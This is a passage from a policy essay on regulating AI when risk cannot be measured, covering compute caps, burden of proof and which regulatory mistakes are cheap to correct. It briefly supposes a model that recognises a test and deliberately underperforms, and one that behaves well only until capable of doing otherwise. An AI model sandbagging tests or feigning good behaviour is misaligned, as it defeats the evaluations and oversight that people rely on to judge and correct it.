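His other two reasons are stronger against a long halt than against modest safeguards. A country that stops building advanced AI gives its rivals a chance to overtake it, but a company loses very little by blocking detailed questions about pathogens.

None of Koonin's three reasons depends on how well anyone can measure capability. A government could use a perfect test to identify a dangerous foreign model, but not to stop it. He therefore favours measures that would help regardless of what other countries do, such as protecting infrastructure, securing model weights and funding research into how models work. He accepts rules on how people use AI and would pursue narrow agreements on subjects such as AI-designed biological weapons.

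In the United States, he would make developers keep records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and share them confidentially with a government body. He also sees merit in letting supervisors require changes before a problem becomes a crisis. Those supervisors would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to intervene.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an unmeasured risk does not justify restriction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they reject three ways to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that past cases don't help because nothing similar has happened, that no accepted theory gives an answer, and that expert forecasts amount to guesses. They think a government needs reasons the public can examine before it imposes burdensome restrictions,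 such as limits on open-weight models. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

The criticism of the estimates is persuasive, but it doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof. A government that restricts AI because of a disputed forecast disadvantages people who reject that forecast, but a company that releases a dangerous model also puts people at risk without their agreement. If nobody can estimate the risk, the company can't justify the release with a low estimate either.

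American federal policy mostly leaves the burden on the government. Koonin reports that a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators, and that the order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing. A separate June order to suspend access to two Anthropic models was an exception, and it gave no details of the security concern.

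### Whether the substitute rules still need measurement

A critic could reply that conservative rules for AI only hide the measurement problem, because the people making decisions under them still rely on beliefs about what a model can do. They need such beliefs to choose a compute cap of 10^24 operations over 10^25, decide which customers may use a model, or judge that it is good enough to control a pump.

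Some decisions need much less information than others. For Opus 4, Anthropic had to notice only that the model was clearly better than the previous one and that Anthropic could no longer be confident the model was safely below the threshold. It did not have to calculate the probability that the model would help a terrorist. Comparing two models on the same test is much easier than estimating the risk from either.

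A comparison can still mislead if the model recognises the test and deliberately performs below its ability, or if nobody tested for the relevant danger. The ASL-3 safeguards on Opus 4 targeted misuse involving weapons of mass destruction, so their classifiers would not have stopped someone from using the model to break into a company's network.

Limiting how a model is used can require the least information about the model itself. In the earlier example of a chemical vessel, engineers had to measure the vessel and its shutdown switch, but not the model. Few uses of a general-purpose model are as easy to confine as that one.

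### Which mistakes are cheap to correct

Since somebody has to guess, a good rule should make it cheap to correct a wrong guess. The cost depends on the direction of the mistake:

| Rule | If the guess is too strict | If the guess is too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Governments can raise the cap, but people lose some benefits in the meantime | Developers can delete a dangerous model only if nobody else has a copy |
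| Data filter | The developer can supply the missing text or train the model further | The developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one |
| Limit on access | The developer can admit more users within days | The developer can cut off users within hours, but can't undo attacks or recover stolen weights |
| Limit on use | The regulator can widen the permit after a trial | The regulator can withdraw the permit, but accidents may already have happened |
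| Proof required before release | The developer can release the model later | The developer can withdraw the model if it has not published the weights |

In every row, a rule that is too strict is easier to undo than one that is too loose, at least in principle. This is the best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers when the possible harm is severe. Temporary restrictions also cost less. In the earlier calculation, the safeguard was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above 1 in 1,000. If better evidence let the developer remove it after a tenth of the time, it would cost a tenth as much and be worthwhile if the chance was above 1 in 10,000.

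The same argument supports a long halt less strongly. Governments could lift a halt at any time, but they couldn't give patients back the years they spent waiting for a drug that AI might have helped to find. If some countries refused to take part, those that halted might also find it hard to catch up.

Strict rules also differ in how easily people can discover that they are too strict. A staged release lets a developer find out whether it was too cautious, but a compute cap prevents developers from building the models that would show whether the cap was too low. Tests of existing models above the cap would become less informative as methods improved.

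Legal procedures can make a simple correction difficult. For example, only a new law can change SB 53's compute threshold. A regulator who expects to guess wrong could give each limit an expiry date and require a new decision to renew it. That would help with limits that are too strict, but it could be dangerous if a necessary limit lapsed because legislators couldn't agree.

### What evidence should change each side's mind

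Supporters of strict defaults should relax a safeguard if good trials find that a model gives dangerous users little help. Researchers could give novices a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, and let half of them use the model without its safeguards. If 10% of unaided novices succeed, a trial would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. A large developer could afford such a trial, but it would take too long to repeat for every new version. If people kept defeating the safeguards, the same supporters should move towards withholding the model.

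The MIRI engineer says the case for a halt would be weaker if developers had a science of cognition that let them predict how an artificial mind would behave and change its motives directly. Repeatedly identifying deceptive models from their internal workings would be a step towards that. A record of helpful behaviour would count for much less, because a model might behave well only until it was capable enough to do otherwise.

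Governments could test Koonin's claim about verification by running exercises in which one team hides large training runs and another tries to find them. If the second team found nearly all of the runs, his objection to compute caps would be much weaker. Evidence that a small group had secretly trained a model as good as the best ones would strengthen it. Koonin expects oversight to become easier as researchers learn more about models' internal workings.

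People who object to acting on unreliable forecasts should give more weight to harm that has already happened, such as the Hugging Face incident and the break-ins by the hacker who used Claude and GPT-5.2. These incidents justify more caution about cyberattacks, but they are much weaker evidence about the chance of extinction. A government that waited for a similar record of extinction would never act, because no such record could exist.
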